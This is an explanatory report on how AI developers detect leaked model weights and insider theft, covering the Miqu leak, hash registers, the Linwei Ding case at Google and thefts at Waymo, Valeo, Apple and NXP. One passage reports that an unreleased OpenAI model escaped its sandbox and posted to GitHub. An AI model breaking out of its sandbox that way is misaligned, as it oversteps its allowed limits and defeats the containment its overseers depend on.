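Around 28 January 2024 a Hugging Face user called miqudev uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b, and an anonymous user posted a link to it on 4chan the same day. In most of the early tests described by The Decoder, the model equalled or beat Mistral's best openly released model. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4* reports that some users wondered whether Mistral had leaked the model on purpose, because the company often released models with little explanation. Others suspected that an employee or a customer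 had leaked it.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X (on 31 January, according to Slashdot) that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had made that model by retraining Llama 2, which Meta had released for general use. Mensch didn't name the employee or the customer, or explain how Mistral had traced the copy. The watermark may have identified the customer, Mistral may have given that version to very few customers, or somebody may have confessed.

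Mensch suggested on the model's Hugging Face page that miqudev might consider attribution, and did not demand removal. Users filled the thread, *Might consider attribution*, with praise and requests for the original weights. Hugging Face's list of removal requests has none from Mistral in the five months after the leak. Another user reported the page in a thread called *Ethical issue(s)*, where a commenter told the staff to ask Mistral before taking anything down. A developer can't count on a host to remove a leaked model before the developer asks.

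### What removal requests achieve

A removal request can take a page offline, but it doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded, and a torrent has no central host to send it to. Requests still make a leaked model harder for casual users to find.

Takedown requests can also affect people who have not infringed. Anlatan listed its 23 forks individually. Meta's contractor reviewed a sample of the forks of llama-dl and declared that all or most of them infringed, so GitHub applied the request to the whole network of 403 repositories. After Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code in 2026, its requests first covered more than 8,000 repositories, according to CPO Magazine. The owners of legitimate forks complained, and Anthropic cut the list to one copy and 96 forks. Checking each fork takes longer, but a developer that skips the check may have to apologise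 to customers whose legitimate forks it took down.

Someone who receives a takedown notice can object. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* explains that the company doesn't judge who is right and mostly checks that the paperwork meets the legal minimum. After a valid objection, GitHub restores the content in 10 to 14 days unless the owner sues. A lawsuit over weights could be hard to win, because lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers numbers produced by a training program.

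The owner should save the evidence before it sends a takedown request, because the account name, upload time and comments on a deleted page may be the only clues to who leaked the files. After Meta's request, *Legal issue(s)*, a post by Hugging Face staff member osanseviero, invited both sides to discuss the matter in public and linked to another discussion. The first person to reply complained that the link was dead. Some hosts also publish the requests, so an owner that hasn't yet decided whether to confirm a leak may confirm it by accident.

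### A register of every copy

Mistral could say within about three days what had leaked and through whom. To do the same, a developer needs a record of every copy of its weights it has given out, including those given to cloud hosts, outside testers and customers who run the model on their own machines.

| Entry for each copy | Use after a leak |
|---|---|
| Recipient, contact and date sent | Finding out whom to call, and the earliest date on which this copy could have leaked |
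| Model version, including the saved training state | Ruling out recipients who had a different version |
| File format and precision | Ruling out recipients who had only a quantised copy, if the leaked weights are more precise than that |
| Size and hash of each file | Recognising an exact copy in minutes |
| Hash of each tensor | Recognising a copy that somebody has repackaged |
| Recipient's mark, if there is one | Telling apart copies that are otherwise the same |
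| Dates of deletion and of any public release | Knowing who should still have the files, and when having them stopped being suspicious |

A large model consists of hundreds or thousands of tensors, which are tables of numbers. Hashing each tensor separately makes it possible to recognize a copy even if a thief has edited the file's description or split one file into ten. Those changes alter the file hashes, but the numbers in the tensors stay the same, so the tensor hashes still match.

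Internal copies are harder to track. Engineers copy weights to test a new chip or shrink a model, and few will fill in a form each time, but the program that exports weights can add each copy to the register automatically. The register should also include any decoy weight files, since a file online that matches a decoy shows which folder the thief reached.

If two customers received identical files, a hash can't show whose copy leaked. The register then gives a list of suspects, and only a different mark in each copy can shorten that list. A mark shows which customer's copy it was but not who leaked it, because the customer may have had a dishonest employee, as Mistral's customer did, or an intruder.

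### First checks on an unknown file

If a colleague sends the security team a link to "leaked" weights with the company's name on them, the team can run the checks below, which are ordered from least to most effort. The first few can take less than an hour.

The team should record where the files appeared by saving the page, its address, the account name, the file list with sizes, and the upload time with its time zone. It should also save the comments, because the uploader may explain there where the files came from. For a torrent, the team should save its identifier and the forum post that linked to it. It should also look for earlier posts, since the first copy anyone notices is often not the original upload.

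**The team can check a file by comparing hashes.** Hugging Face displays a hash for each large file, so the team can often search the register without downloading anything. Torrents contain a hash of each piece of the data, which the team can compare with its own files on an offline machine. If it has to download a torrent, it should switch off uploading first, because otherwise it could distribute its own weights. It should also check whether the hashes match those of public models.

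Common weight formats begin with a list of every tensor's name and dimensions, and some include the architecture and the tokenizer, which splits text into the fragments the model processes. The team can read this without running the model, and often by downloading only the start of the file. The vocabulary and the number and width of the layers have to fit the company's model. An unusual vocabulary entry, such as a marker the company invented for an internal tool, is better evidence than the model's name, which anyone can type in.

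File size is a quick check, as it was for TeamPCP's archive. A 40-gigabyte file can't contain a whole trillion-parameter model even at 2 bits per parameter, though it could contain a smaller model or a fragment.

Matching shapes can make a file a candidate but can't prove where it came from. Miqu was built on Llama 2, so someone who looked only at its architecture could have taken it for one of the many public models with the same base. Mismatched shapes are fairly good evidence that a file isn't a copy, but a thief can change the shapes by removing layers or adding words to the vocabulary.

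If the company marks each recipient's copy of the model, the few people who know how to test for the marks should check the file right away, before anyone announces a leak.

If the tensor shapes match but the file hashes don't, the team needs to compare the weights statistically. This requires the full files, a computer with enough storage and someone who knows the method.

The team should run the model and chat with it only after these checks. The model's answer when asked who made it is poor evidence, because models trained on web text have often picked up other models' descriptions of themselves. Files in older weight formats can run hidden code when loaded, so the team should use an isolated machine.

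### Why quantising changes every hash

Changing a single digit of a single weight gives a completely different hash, and quantising changes almost every weight.

In a simple 4-bit method, the program takes a small group of weights, often 32, and finds the largest, ignoring signs. It divides that by 8 to get a step, then stores each weight as a whole number of steps. If the largest weight is −0.4000, the step is 0.05:

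| Original weight | Stored number | Value after quantising |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1234 | 2 | 0.10 |
| −0.0871 | −2 | −0.10 |
| 0.3012 | 6 | 0.30 |
| −0.4000 | −8 | −0.40 |
| 0.0419 | 1 | 0.05 |

Only −0.40 in the last column equals its original value, so the tensor's hash changes. But each value is within half a step of the weight it came from, and the pattern of signs and magnitudes survives. The statistical comparison relies on the fact that training an unrelated model wouldn't reproduce that pattern across billions of weights.

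A developer can make hash checks more useful by quantising its own weights with the popular free tools, at their usual settings, and adding the resulting hashes to the register. The tensor hashes should match exactly if the leaker used the same version of the same tool, but the developer learns very little if they don't match.

Quantising also leaves a trace. Converting a 4-bit file back to 16 bits per weight restores its full size, but each group of weights still has at most 16 different values. Users in the *Might consider attribution* thread said that people had converted Miqu back to 16 bits several times, and one pointed out that the result isn't the same as the original 16-bit weights. A developer who finds a full-size file should check for this pattern before concluding that somebody has leaked the original weights. If the pattern is there, anyone who had the quantised version could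 have made the file.

### Fake and mislabelled leaks

Nobody has counted how many "leaked" models are fakes, but fakes are easy to make. Anyone can rename a public model, or merge two of them, and upload the result under a famous company's name. Comparing the file with public models catches most renamed copies, but a hash search will miss a copy that has been re-quantised.

Some files are genuine but aren't stolen. On 20 October 2022 Stability AI asked Hugging Face to remove version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, an image model, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. The uploader was Runway, which had helped create the model and said it had every right to publish it. Stability AI soon withdrew the request. It might have avoided the embarrassment by checking who else held the weights and on what terms, which is another use for a register.

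Two model files can partly match because both derive from the same earlier model. NovelAI's model is based on Stable Diffusion, and NovelAI tells people who download the official V1 release that they can copy the missing components from the original Stable Diffusion. Finding those components in a suspicious file would therefore not show that the file came from NovelAI. NovelAI's own V1 weights have also been much weaker evidence of theft since August 2024, because anyone could have downloaded them legally from then on.

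Accusations can also come from strangers. The Hugging Face thread that reproduces Anlatan's complaints to Google is mainly an attack on another model, Anything V3, whose publisher supposedly confessed to copying. The complaints were real, but they concerned notebooks that distributed NovelAI's files, so they were not evidence about Anything V3. Other users dismissed the accuser as a spammer with no connection to Anlatan. Those users may have been wrong about the model's ancestry, which only a comparison of the weights could settle.

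Headlines can also wrongly suggest that a model's weights have leaked. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms leaked model marks a "step change" in reasoning* describes how a faulty setting exposed nearly 3,000 of Anthropic's internal documents in 2026. The documents revealed that an unreleased model existed but didn't include its weights. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI paused an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment, and posted to GitHub. A model can do that through the tools connected to it while its weights stay on the company's servers.

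No weight leak in 2025 or 2026 is as well documented publicly as those of NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu. The Fireworks break-ins exposed incomplete models, but the public learned of them from the host, not from files on a forum.

Criminals exploit people's curiosity about leaks. WatchGuard, a security company, reports that within hours of the Claude Code leak, somebody was using the code as bait in GitHub repositories that spread malware. A supposed leak of weights would work as well, and the developer's own staff would be likely victims because they have the best reason to look. They should report any link they find and let the security team download the files.

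### Thieves who want no audience

The LLaMA torrent appeared a week after Meta began to share the weights, so the detection lag can't have been much longer than that. The lag for Miqu is less clear. Mensch said that Mistral finished the main training on 27 September 2023, the day it released another model, Mistral 7B. The customer's employee could have copied the file at any time in the next four months, and Mistral learned of it only when he, or somebody he gave it to, decided to post it online.

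A leaker who wants others to use a model has to tell them where it is, and the owner can read the same forums. Stable Diffusion reportedly reached 4chan this way shortly before its planned release in August 2022, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*. A competitor or a foreign government has reason to keep stolen weights secret, because publishing them would give every other competitor the same advantage and prompt the owner to investigate. Such a thief can run the model on its own machines for years, or use it in a product that shows customers only the model's answers.

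The public cases leave out thieves who keep the weights private, and only for that reason do they suggest that owners find out within days. A developer that has searched Hugging Face and 4chan every day for a year and found nothing has good evidence that nobody has openly published its weights, but almost none that no outsider has them.

A private copy may appear online later, for instance if the thief loses interest in an outdated model or another thief steals it. By then the developer may have deleted the access logs from the time of the theft. The register takes up little space, so the developer can keep it indefinitely and could use it to identify which version leaked and who had been given a copy.

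## Following up signs that an employee took secrets

A thief who keeps stolen files off the internet may still give himself away when he looks for a job or investors, because he has to tell them what he can do. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, gave himself away in a presentation in Beijing. His case is probably the best-documented theft of AI secrets by an employee, because a jury spent two and a half weeks hearing the evidence. Google had recorded his uploads as they happened, but nobody there found them until someone outside the company reported the presentation.

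### How the uploads went unnoticed

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs the chips in its AI data centres. His job gave him access to many of the documents he later took. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. Without telling Google, he also became chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Beijing startup, during that period and had founded his own company, Zhisuan, by the end of May 2023.

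He pasted text and screenshots from the documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those instead of the originals. Google had software that checked uploads for confidential material. The Wire China, a magazine that covered the trial, quotes Matt Linton of Google's security team, who testified that copying and pasting stripped out the details the software relied on, such as the author's identity and the internal folder.

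Google's software also recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day. Ding uploaded 129 files on the first day, or about one event in 46,000 at that rate, so nobody reading the log would have noticed them. A program that totaled what each employee sent to personal accounts might have caught them, because few people are likely to send themselves 129 PDFs in a day. This kind of check doesn't depend on labels, so copying and pasting wouldn't defeat it.

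### The alert of December 2023

On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account, and Google detected the upload. Some of the files contained information about Google employees, so investigators suspected he might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues. A Google investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video on 8 December. It was one in the morning in Beijing, and Fuller later testified that the room was very dark and that Ding didn't seem to be in the office. Ding said he had kept the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all his copies, and Fuller closed the case.

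This procedure relied on the suspect's word and asked him to destroy the evidence. Ding still had the earlier uploads, which Google didn't discover during this inquiry. The Justice Department said after the trial that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, so he must have done it after signing the statement. A search of his full history on 8 December could have found the earlier uploads three weeks sooner, without any outside help.

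Google also missed a clue about where Ding was. On 4, 6 and 8 December an intern, at his request, scanned his badge at the entrance to his building in California. Google's Impossible Location Signal was supposed to warn the security team when an employee's badge and network address were in different places. The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag the mismatch, but doesn't explain why. The intern testified that employees often swiped badges for each other after Google told staff to return to the office. If so, many alerts would have been about people avoiding the office rather than stealing, and the security team may have learned to ignore them.

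### The tip and the week that followed

Around 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing on 24 November. MiraclePlus, the startup programme that had accepted his company, ran the event. Nobody has said publicly who told Google. Google learned of his appearance there 587 days after the first upload and 241 days after the last one in that series.

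The presentation showed that Ding had a second job and was selling his knowledge of Google's systems, but not that he had copied anything. Investigators then found proof of the copying in Google's logs, which they searched back to May 2022. If Google had kept logs for only the usual 90 days, the search would have reached back only to 30 September 2023 and missed all the uploads, which had ended that May.

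Google cut off Ding's network access about an hour after the tip but didn't lock his laptop until the next morning. In between, he entered the campus on a guest badge and deleted thousands of PDFs from the laptop, but the copies in his personal account survived. Google collected the laptop on 4 January 2024 and referred the case to the FBI the next day. Agents searched his home on 6 January, when he had a one-way ticket to Beijing for the following day, and searched the account on 13 January.

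### How the known losses grew

| Date | Stage | What investigators said Ding had taken |
|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2023 | Google's first inquiry | 66 files |
| 5 March 2024 | First indictment, 4 counts | More than 500 confidential files, not including the 66 |
| 4 February 2025 | Second indictment, 14 counts | More than 1,000 |
| January 2026 | Trial | More than 1,200 documents, totalling over 14,000 pages; 105 alleged trade secrets |

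The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024) already described the contents of the account that the FBI had searched that January, so the later increase probably came from going through the same files more thoroughly. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) gives the total as 14,000 files, apparently confusing files with pages, and Mint was still using the figure of 500 in September 2026. A company that may have lost material in a case like this should take its figures from the latest court document rather than from news reports.

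The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the seven counts of economic espionage, which require proof that the thief intended or knew that his conduct would benefit a foreign government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge found too little evidence that Ding had this in mind when he copied the files. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as finding no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. Ding had applied to a Chinese government talent programme, but only in December 2023, seven months after the main uploads ended.

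The seven convictions for stealing trade secrets stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Prosecutors had wanted nearly six years, according to Atkins's *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (2026). Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported on 20 October that the Justice Department was appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts.

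### Cases that the employer's monitoring caught

In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential files to his own storage in July, shortly before he left for a job at OpenAI. xAI said it had found the copying in a routine review of its security logs about two and a half weeks later.

In February 2026 federal prosecutors charged three engineers with stealing secrets about phone processors from Google and other companies and sending some of them to Iran. Prosecutors said that Google's security systems had detected one of the engineers moving files in August 2023, and that Google had cut off her access. She signed a statement denying that she had shared anything outside the company. Prosecutors say that the statement was false and that she later photographed a screen at another company, which would leave no record of a file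 transfer.

These accounts come from the accusers. If they are right, monitoring can find this kind of theft within weeks, compared with 587 days in Ding's case. Li and the Google engineer allegedly moved files in ways that their employers' software recognised, whereas Ding had disguised what he was doing.

### Which public traces to watch

Ding's search for money and status left a series of traces, but outsiders could see only some of them.

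| Trace | Date in 2023 | Who could see it | Time since the last upload in May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application to MiraclePlus | 30 May | MiraclePlus staff | 28 days |
| Incorporation of Zhisuan | October | Anyone who searched China's company register | 5 to 6 months |
| Presentation to investors | 24 November | The audience | 206 days |
| MiraclePlus's article about the event | 25 November | Anyone online | 207 days |
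| Application to a talent programme | December | Programme staff | About 7 months |

The article named Ding and described the computing platform he had built at Google. Someone searching for the company's name in Chinese startup news could have found it 34 days before the tip arrived. Even then, the main uploads would have been almost seven months old. Searching public sources can reveal a theft sooner, but a thief may not leave a public trace until long after the copying.

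Company registers can help an employer check a suspicion about a particular employee, but they are a poor way to find suspects, because many people share a name and the employer may know an employee's name only in Roman letters while the register uses Chinese characters. Talent programmes seldom publish applications, though some announce the people they select. Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after filing, so it is a late signal, but it gives engineers a dated technical description to compare with internal documents.

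A developer can search online conference programmes, startup announcements and investors' articles each week for its own name, internal project names and unusual technical phrases. The searches should cover the main languages of the countries where its competitors work.

Requests for references are another source of outside signals. MiraclePlus asked Ding for two professional references, and he named a Google vice president, Aamer Mahmood. Prosecutors said that the email address he supplied was a fake account he had set up. A MiraclePlus intern wrote to it and got a friendly reply. If the intern had written to Mahmood's real address, Google could have heard about the application months before the presentation. Managers should report any unexpected reference request for somebody who still works for them.

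### What to do with a tip about an employee

The security team should first save the conference page or article, which the organiser may remove, and write down who sent the tip and when. Next it should check that the person named is the employee. A photograph, career history and travel dates are better evidence than a name.

Having a side business isn't proof of theft. Ding's lawyers argued that he had followed a common path for Silicon Valley entrepreneurs, and that the notes were meant to help him remember his work. Nobody publishes figures on how many tips about employees turn out to be innocent. The team should therefore settle the question from the logs, and do so before the employee knows about the inquiry:

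- Preserve all logs for the employee's accounts and devices, and copy the laptop's disk remotely if possible.
- Search uploads, downloads, printing and external drives back to the employee's first day, or as far as the logs go. A search limited to the latest alert would have found only Ding's 66 files.
- Count and open the files themselves instead of relying on confidentiality labels, and look for PDFs or archives that the employee created in bulk.
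- Compare badge records with network addresses and camera footage. Google did this on 29 December and saw the intern using Ding's badge.
- Check who else had access to the same material, in case a colleague helped or the logs point to the wrong person.

If the logs show copying, the company should block the employee's network account, laptop, phone and badge at the same time, then interview the employee with a lawyer present. If the employee admits having files at home or in a personal account, the company should ask to have an outside examiner copy them before anyone deletes them. A signed statement from the employee is still useful because a false one can be used as evidence later, but the company shouldn't close the case because it has one.

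The company should run the same log search when anyone with access to weights, training code or chip designs resigns. Ding gave notice on 26 December, less than three weeks after the first inquiry. A routine check of his history would have revealed the uploads even without the tip.

### When to bring in prosecutors

TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* quotes Google as saying it "quickly referred the case to law enforcement". The referral came a week after the tip and two days before Ding's flight, so the FBI had about a day to get a warrant. A company should call its FBI contact on the day it confirms copying from its logs, or earlier if the employee is about to leave the country. Agents can get warrants for homes and private accounts, which a company can't search on its own.

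The company needn't wait for proof that the employee used the material. The jury convicted Ding of theft although prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the secrets to anybody or opened the notes after uploading them. Prosecutors did have to prove that the documents were trade secrets, meaning that they were valuable because they were secret and that Google had taken reasonable steps to protect them. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports the defence's argument that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents. The defence also pointed out that Google had marked a cartoon "Confidential". A developer will have a stronger case if it can show that only a few people could open the files.

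A referral also has drawbacks. The government decides whether and when to charge anyone, and a trial makes the company's security failures public. A lawsuit leaves the company in control of the case and can move faster. For example, a judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI for a competitor soon after xAI sued him. A company can do both, but it should ask the agents before suing, since the lawsuit will alert the suspect.

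### What an indictment tells other companies

A company can also learn from an indictment in somebody else's case. The charges against Ding became public on 6 March 2024, 68 days after Google learned of his presentation and 655 days after his first upload. In the Iran case, nearly two and a half years passed between Google's alert and the charges. An indictment therefore comes too late to stop the copying, and prosecutors bring one only when they have a suspect and enough evidence.

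Even so, an indictment contains details that companies rarely publish. The indictment of Ding described his method, so another developer could paste a confidential page into a notes app, upload it as a PDF and see whether its monitoring detected this. It also named Rongshu, Zhisuan and MiraclePlus, so other companies could check whether current or recent employees had ties to them. Ding's previous employers could look at which files he had opened before he left.

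Google rented parts of its data centres to other AI developers, and the stolen documents described the hardware and software in those data centres. Those customers had reason to ask Google whether the documents included their own configurations. The first indictment listed secrets about processors and the software that manages them. The second, 11 months later, added Google's custom network card. A customer that had read only the first could have thought its network was unaffected.

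In October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. A developer can check its investors, suppliers and customers against sanctions lists, but these sanctions came more than three years after the uploads ended.

An indictment also gives only the prosecution's side. A company that took the 2025 charges as proof of a theft for the Chinese government would have had to revise that conclusion in August 2026, and may have to revise it again after the appeal.

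### The risk of suspecting people by nationality

The US government's China Initiative led to mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin, and the Biden administration ended it in 2022 after criticism from rights groups. A developer could run into similar problems if it responded to the case of Ding, a Chinese engineer who took secrets for a Chinese startup, by watching its Chinese employees more closely. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that Chhabria said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought the case if it had involved another country. He later let the theft convictions stand and rejected Ding's claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury, according to Law360.

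Screening by nationality also works badly. Suppose 1,000 employees can access a developer's secrets, and 200 of them were born in China. Suppose also, for the sake of argument, that one in 200 of the Chinese-born employees will steal something, compared with one in 800 of the others. Each group then contains one thief. If the developer watches only the Chinese-born employees, it puts 199 innocent people under suspicion and misses one of the two thieves, even though theft is four times as common in that group in this example.

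Real cases also support this. The engineers charged in February 2026 allegedly sent secrets to Iran, while Li and the engineer who took files from Waymo were leaving for American competitors. In the United States, treating employees differently because of their national origin is also generally illegal. It may discourage colleagues from reporting real concerns if they expect the company to judge the person's background instead of the evidence.

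The developer should therefore write down in advance what will trigger an inquiry, and apply the same criteria to everyone with the same access. The list could include bulk uploads to a personal account, an undeclared company in the same field, a badge used in one country while the employee's laptop is in another, and a public claim to be able to rebuild the employer's system. Before opening a case on a tip, the investigator can ask whether the same facts would justify an inquiry if the new company were in Toronto. Ding's presentation would pass that test, because he offered investors a copy of Google's platform while Google still employed him.

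## How thefts in autonomous driving and chipmaking came to light

Self-driving car companies and chipmakers have been going to court over stolen technology for longer than AI developers have, so it is easier to find out who first noticed each theft. Often it was someone who wasn't looking for stolen files, such as a manager handling a resignation or investigators working for an airline.

### Waymo found the downloads before the email arrived

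Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project. In February 2017 it sued Uber, which had put Anthony Levandowski, one of the project's former managers, in charge of its own self-driving cars. Waymo (2017) began its public post about the lawsuit with an email that a supplier had sent it, apparently by mistake. The email included drawings of a circuit board for Uber's LiDAR, a laser sensor that maps a car's surroundings. Waymo then said that Levandowski had downloaded over 14,000 files before he resigned. A reader would naturally assume from this order that the email had led Waymo to discover the downloads.

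The judge in the case gave a different order of events. The dates below come from his ruling on Waymo's request for an injunction, *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al* (Alsup, 2017).

| Date | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2015 | Levandowski tells a coworker, Pierre-Yves Droz, that Uber would be interested in buying Waymo's LiDAR team | Droz |
| 11 December 2015 | He downloads 9.7 gigabytes from Waymo's design server | Only Levandowski, as far as the ruling goes |
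| 5 January 2016 | He tells Droz that he plans to "replicate" Waymo's LiDAR at a new company | Droz |
| 27 January 2016 | He resigns without notice | Waymo |
| By March 2016 | Uber has a forensic firm examine his files and devices before it buys his startup, Otto | Uber |
| Summer 2016 | Waymo becomes suspicious because employees are leaving abruptly to join him | Waymo |
| About October 2016 | Gary Brown, a forensic engineer at Google, finds the downloads | Waymo |
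| 13 December 2016 | The supplier's email reaches a Waymo employee | Waymo |

The email came 368 days after the main download, but Waymo had known about the copying for about two months. Its own search had taken about ten months to find it. A search of Levandowski's records in January, when he told Droz about his plans, would have come less than four weeks after the main download. Levandowski had connected a storage card to his laptop for about eight hours on 14 December and wiped the laptop four days later. Waymo (2017) said in its complaint that he then used the laptop for a few minutes and never again.

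Uber may well have known about the theft before Waymo did. Judge Alsup concluded that when Uber bought Otto for about $680 million in August 2016, it knew or should have known that Levandowski had kept Waymo's files. A buyer that examines a founder's devices may find another company's secrets on them, but it has a strong motive not to tell that company.

### What the supplier's email added

The email gave Waymo evidence that someone was using the files, which the download logs could not. Staff at Gorilla Circuits, which made LiDAR components for Waymo, had accidentally included a Waymo employee, William Grossman, on an internal email with the subject line "OTTO FILES". The attached drawings showed a board that, according to Waymo, closely resembled its own latest design. Uber argued that Waymo should have sued in October, when it discovered the downloads, but Alsup found it reasonable for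 Waymo to wait until it had evidence of use.

Waymo then looked for more evidence in public records. On 3 February 2017 it asked Nevada's government for Otto's filings, and six days later it received a document in which Otto described an "in-house custom built" LiDAR with 64 lasers. Waymo called the document "the final piece of the puzzle" and sued two weeks later. In its complaint, it misdated the request to 2016.

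Waymo's expert witness, Gregory Kintz, used the drawings and the Nevada filing to predict under oath that Uber's sensor sent and received its beams through a single lens, which would have infringed Waymo's patents. When Waymo got access to the sensor Uber was actually developing, it found no such lens, and Judge Alsup called Kintz "flat-out wrong". The filing had described an earlier device that Uber abandoned in October 2016.

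The board itself was better evidence. Judge Alsup found that Uber's sensor matched Waymo's in at least one precise feature of its circuit boards, and that Uber couldn't credibly explain the match. One Uber engineer said the value was "easy to type", and neither side had shown that any published design used it. Alsup gave no weight to other resemblances. Waymo claimed 121 trade secrets, and he dismissed the first on its list as "Optics 101", something any engineer in the field would know.

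An AI developer could make both of Waymo's mistakes. It might see one real match and assume that the rest of a rival's system is copied too, or it might treat common knowledge in its field as its own secret.

Not every download was clear evidence of theft, either. Brown's search also found eight documents that two other employees had exported before joining Otto. One of these employees, Sameer Kshirsagar, swore that he had needed his five documents for his work at Waymo and had taken no copies with him. This may be true, since people who are about to leave a company still have work to do.

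Uber said that its searches hadn't found any of the 14,000 files on its servers. Alsup was unimpressed, since Levandowski could have kept the files on his own devices and consulted them there. Alsup thought such use might be "virtually untraceable". The companies settled before a jury could decide, and Google's parent company received $245 million in Uber shares, according to Gizmodo. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to one of 33 counts. He was sentenced to 18 months in prison, fined $95,000 and ordered to pay about $756,000 in restitution, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

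### Valeo's code on a shared screen

The French car-parts maker Valeo learned of a theft by accident. Its engineer Mohammad Moniruzzaman left for Nvidia in 2021. Valeo alleged that he had first downloaded all the source code for its parking and driving assistance software, according to Fortune (2023). Both companies were supplying technology for the same Mercedes-Benz project, so he still met his old colleagues on video calls. During one in March 2022, he shared his screen and they saw Valeo's code on it.

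Valeo's engineers were immediately sure the code was theirs because it was a verbatim copy, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Settles Trade Secrets Case Over Engineer Who Stole Data* (2025). Source code is full of odd variable names, comments and spelling mistakes that two teams would never produce independently, so the engineers didn't need to compare the whole program. But they saw the code only through a lot of luck, about a year after it was copied. The thief had joined a company that worked with his old employer, had the stolen files open during a call and shared the wrong window with people who had written the code.

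Midpage, a legal research site, reports that German authorities found Moniruzzaman had unlawfully taken and kept Valeo's documents, and that a German court convicted him. Nvidia, which Lapsus$ had extorted weeks before the call, put him on leave, dismissed him and tried to remove everything he had contributed to its software.

Valeo sued anyway, claiming that Nvidia had saved millions of dollars in development costs, "perhaps hundreds of millions" (Valeo, 2023). It also said that tainted code was still accessible at Nvidia after the clean-up, and that a second former engineer had Valeo files, though he denied using them at Nvidia. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected part of Valeo's case and let the rest proceed. The companies settled on undisclosed terms in December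 2025, a month before the trial was due, so no jury decided how much of Nvidia's software came from Valeo's.

An AI developer's engineers also share screens with former employees, in joint projects and supplier meetings. If they recognise the developer's material on a former employee's screen, they should take a screenshot, note the time and who was present, and tell the security team after the call. They should not comment during the call, because a thief who realises what he has shown can delete the files within minutes.

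### Apple's car project

Apple had two thefts from its secret car project within a year, and both were discovered through people around the thief. In April 2018 Xiaolang Zhang, who designed circuit boards for the project, returned from paternity leave and told his manager he was resigning, moving to China and planning to work for Xpeng, a Chinese electric car maker. The manager found him evasive and called in Apple's product security team. According to the FBI agent who wrote the criminal complaint, the team saw that Zhang's network activity had risen steeply in his last days at Apple. Camera footage showed him entering the labs on a Saturday evening during his leave and carrying out a box. Zhang admitted to Apple that he had taken circuit boards and a server from the lab and copied files to his wife's laptop.

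The first sign that Xiaolang Zhang had stolen files from Apple's autonomous car project appeared within days of the copying. Agents arrested him in July 2018 at San Jose airport as he was about to board a flight to China. He pleaded guilty in 2022, and in February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 120 days in prison and ordered him to pay about $147,000.

The second case began in January 2019, when an Apple employee reported that a colleague, Jizhong Chen, was taking photographs with a wide-angle lens in a secure work area. Apple's investigators found that he had copied his work laptop to a personal hard drive and had more than 2,000 confidential files, including manuals and diagrams. He had applied for a job at a Chinese competitor. Agents arrested him the day before he was due to fly to China, and prosecutors charged him with stealing trade secrets. He had joined Apple in June 2018, so the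 copying began at most about seven months before the report.

Both reports depended on someone, a manager in one case and a colleague in the other, being willing to speak up about a coworker without proof of copying. Zhang's manager had only an odd conversation to go on, but he reported it to people who could read the logs. Nobody did the same in January 2016, when Levandowski talked about replicating Waymo's technology.

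### An airline's investigators find the intruder at NXP

The break-in at the Dutch chipmaker NXP came to light because the same hackers tried to break into an airline. Chimera, a Chinese group, had access to NXP's network from late 2017 until early 2020, according to van Gerven's *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP’s network for two years*, a summary of an investigation by the Dutch newspaper NRC. The hackers got in partly by using account details from earlier data breaches elsewhere, Innovation Origins reports. They returned every few weeks to look for new data.

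In September 2019 the group tried to get into the systems of Transavia, a Dutch airline. Transavia noticed a month later and hired the security company Fox-IT. NL Times reports that Fox-IT's investigators saw connections to network addresses in Eindhoven, where NXP has its headquarters. Transavia told NXP in January 2020, and NXP hired Fox-IT too. Van Gerven describes the connections as coming *from* NXP's addresses, which would mean that the hackers were using its network to attack others. Either way, the connections were recorded in another company's logs, which NXP had no way of seeing.

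The hackers were in the network for more than two years before Transavia called, and they kept copying files during that time. The detection lag therefore ranged from over two years for files taken in late 2017 to a few weeks for files taken at the end of 2019.

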